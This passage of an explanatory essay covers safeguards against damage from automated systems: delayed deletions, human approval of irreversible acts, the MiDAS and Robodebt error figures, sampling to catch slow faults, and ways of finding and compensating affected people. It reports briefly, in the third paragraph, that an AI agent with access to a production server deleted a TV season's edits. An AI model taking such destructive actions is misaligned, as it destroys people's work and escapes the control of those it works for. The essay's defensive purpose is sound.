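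Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. According to a separate article by Abdelwahab, the software marks the data for deletion and calculates a time 48 hours ahead. If nobody cancels the request before then, it deletes the data.

This is a better defence than instructing agents to be careful, because it works regardless of the agent's reasoning. However, someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, which is likely for a live database but not for an archive that accountants open once a quarter. The undo can also fail. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), another Railway customer describes reattaching an accidentally deleted volume during the undo period and still being unable to read the data. An organisation should practise recovery on test data before it relies on an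 undo period.

A delay also doesn't help if the agent can cancel it or delete the backups separately. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes a worse outcome from October 2026, in which "hundreds of days" of production work were lost and the premiere was postponed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. The simplest protection would have been a copy on a system the agent couldn't reach.

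A person should approve each act that no copy or delay can reverse, such as publishing a customer's medical details. The approval request has to contain enough information to judge the act. A tired employee may quickly approve "Delete volume 3d2c?" but has a reason to stop at "Delete the live bookings database, last changed two minutes ago, no other copy?" It also helps if the agent asks rarely, because a supervisor who has to approve every harmless file change gets into the habit of clicking "approve".

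### Slow faults at a large scale

A fault can also do great damage slowly if nobody stops it. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of unemployed people in Michigan of fraud. The state later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017).

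| How Michigan had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often give a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier, partial review described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 85% figure covers all the computer-only cases that people hadn't appealed, so it is the better estimate for that group.

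The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but hadn't meant to commit fraud. The system may often have identified a real overpayment, then, but wrongly labeled it fraud. WKAR (2017), a Michigan public broadcaster, reports that people lost wages and tax refunds, and that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 of them.

The state also reversed 44% of the cases investigators worked on, so their involvement didn't prevent mistakes. The two rows don't measure how much investigators helped, because the computer may have sent them different kinds of cases.

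MiDAS was slow enough for people to check. Michigan later reversed about 34,000 of its computer-only findings, which it had made over 22 months at a rate of roughly 50 a day. A careful review of 50 random findings at the end of the first week would have found about 40 wrong, and the state could have stopped after a few hundred mistakes. Even ordinary after-the-fact review would have prevented most of the harm, though it is a poor way to supervise fraud accusations, which people should check before they take effect.

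Government Technology reports that records obtained by journalists show officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped using the system without human checks. Assuming errors came at the average rate, the system made about 18,000 of its wrong computer-only findings in that last year.

Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted even longer, from about July 2015 to November 2019. The government used automated income matching to claim back welfare payments. Its method spread a person's income evenly over a period, although entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight. A woman who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, would be treated as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. She would therefore appear to have hidden earnings while unemployed, and if she couldn't explain the difference, she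 would receive a debt.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It continued despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting the method and legal advice that it was unlawful. The government already had these warnings, so better monitoring wouldn't have solved the problem. In the exposure formula, "hours to detect and fix" has to include the time managers spend refusing to accept bad news. One partial remedy is to decide in advance what evidence will require stopping a system, and to give someone who doesn't depend on its success the power to stop it.

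### When each error is tiny

Small errors can build up without any one of them being as visible as a false fraud charge. Suppose a change to the marketplace filter adds 200 wrong blocks a day to the usual 1,000. The share of all listings it blocks rises from 2.00% to 2.02%, which is too small a rise to trigger the automatic stop. After 60 days the change has caused 12,000 wrong blocks, more than the fault that lasted 28 hours.

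Automatic stops are good at finding sudden faults, but sampling over a long period is better at finding slow ones, such as a rise in the share of wrong blocks from 5% to about 6%. One audit sample of 1,000 blocks probably wouldn't reveal that increase. But if moderators check 100 blocks a day, after 60 days they have 6,000 verdicts, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, which is small enough to show it.

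The small errors may also fall on the same people. A seller who has one lamp blocked by mistake spends ten minutes on an appeal. If her wording triggers the filter and it wrongly blocks three listings a week, she spends 26 hours a year on appeals. The marketplace can find such sellers by counting reversed blocks per seller as well as per day.

### Finding and compensating everyone affected

Once an organisation knows about a fault, it shouldn't wait for complaints. Sellers contested only 1.4% of the marketplace listings that Facebook removed in the EU in early 2025. At that rate, about 160 of the 11,700 sellers with wrongly blocked listings would contest the decision. In Michigan, appeals had resolved about 7% of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period (4,955 cases), and the state had to look for the rest.

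The marketplace could use its decision log to find the affected sellers:

1. Set the period. The version numbers in the log show when the faulty filter started and stopped making decisions.
2. Rerun the decisions. In those 28 hours it made about 35,000 blocks. Engineers put the stored inputs through the corrected version and list the roughly 12,000 that it would publish.
3. Check the list. Moderators review a random 300 of the 12,000. If 3% break the rules after all, restoring everything would also release about 360 violations, so they check the most suspicious ones individually first.
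4. Check the remainder. They also sample the 23,000 blocks that the corrected version would repeat, in case the repair missed part of the fault.
5. Restore and explain. The marketplace puts the listings back and tells the sellers what happened, including those who never complained.
6. Follow the consequences. Engineers remove any penalty points, account restrictions or training labels that resulted from the wrong blocks.

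People easily forget the last step, which is to remove the errors from the record. If 40 mistaken blocks remain in a seller's history, the next version of the filter may treat her as a repeat offender. In public systems, copies of a wrong decision can spread further, from a benefits office to tax collectors, employers and prosecutors.

Compensation involves a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Suppose assessing one seller's loss takes half an hour of staff time and costs €15. Assessing all 11,700 sellers' losses would cost about €175,000, to pay out perhaps €233,000 in compensation. The marketplace could instead pay everyone €20 automatically and let people with larger losses make a claim. The lamp-maker could send her sales records and ask for her €700.

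The new Robodebt settlement uses a similar structure. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Eligible people who had money taken for unlawful debts can generally choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Some others can receive A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for a psychiatric injury. Administration may cost up to A$60 million.

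The settlement also covers close relatives and partners who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt materially contributed to. The judge described suffering "for which no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

Compensation for Australia's robodebt scheme has been very slow. The government had already cancelled or refunded debts, and paid about A$112 million under an earlier settlement, before a royal commission uncovered evidence that led to a new one. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the expected dates for fixed payments as October 2026 to March 2027. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began. People also had to register by May 2026, so anyone who missed the notices won't be paid. A marketplace doesn't need a registration deadline if it still has its sellers' bank details.

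Repair on this timescale is possible only if the records still exist. Under the retention plan described earlier, the marketplace deletes listing descriptions after 90 days. If engineers discover on day 80 that a rule has been wrong from the start, they have ten days before the marketplace deletes the first affected descriptions. They should suspend deletion for every decision the rule affected before they repair the rule.
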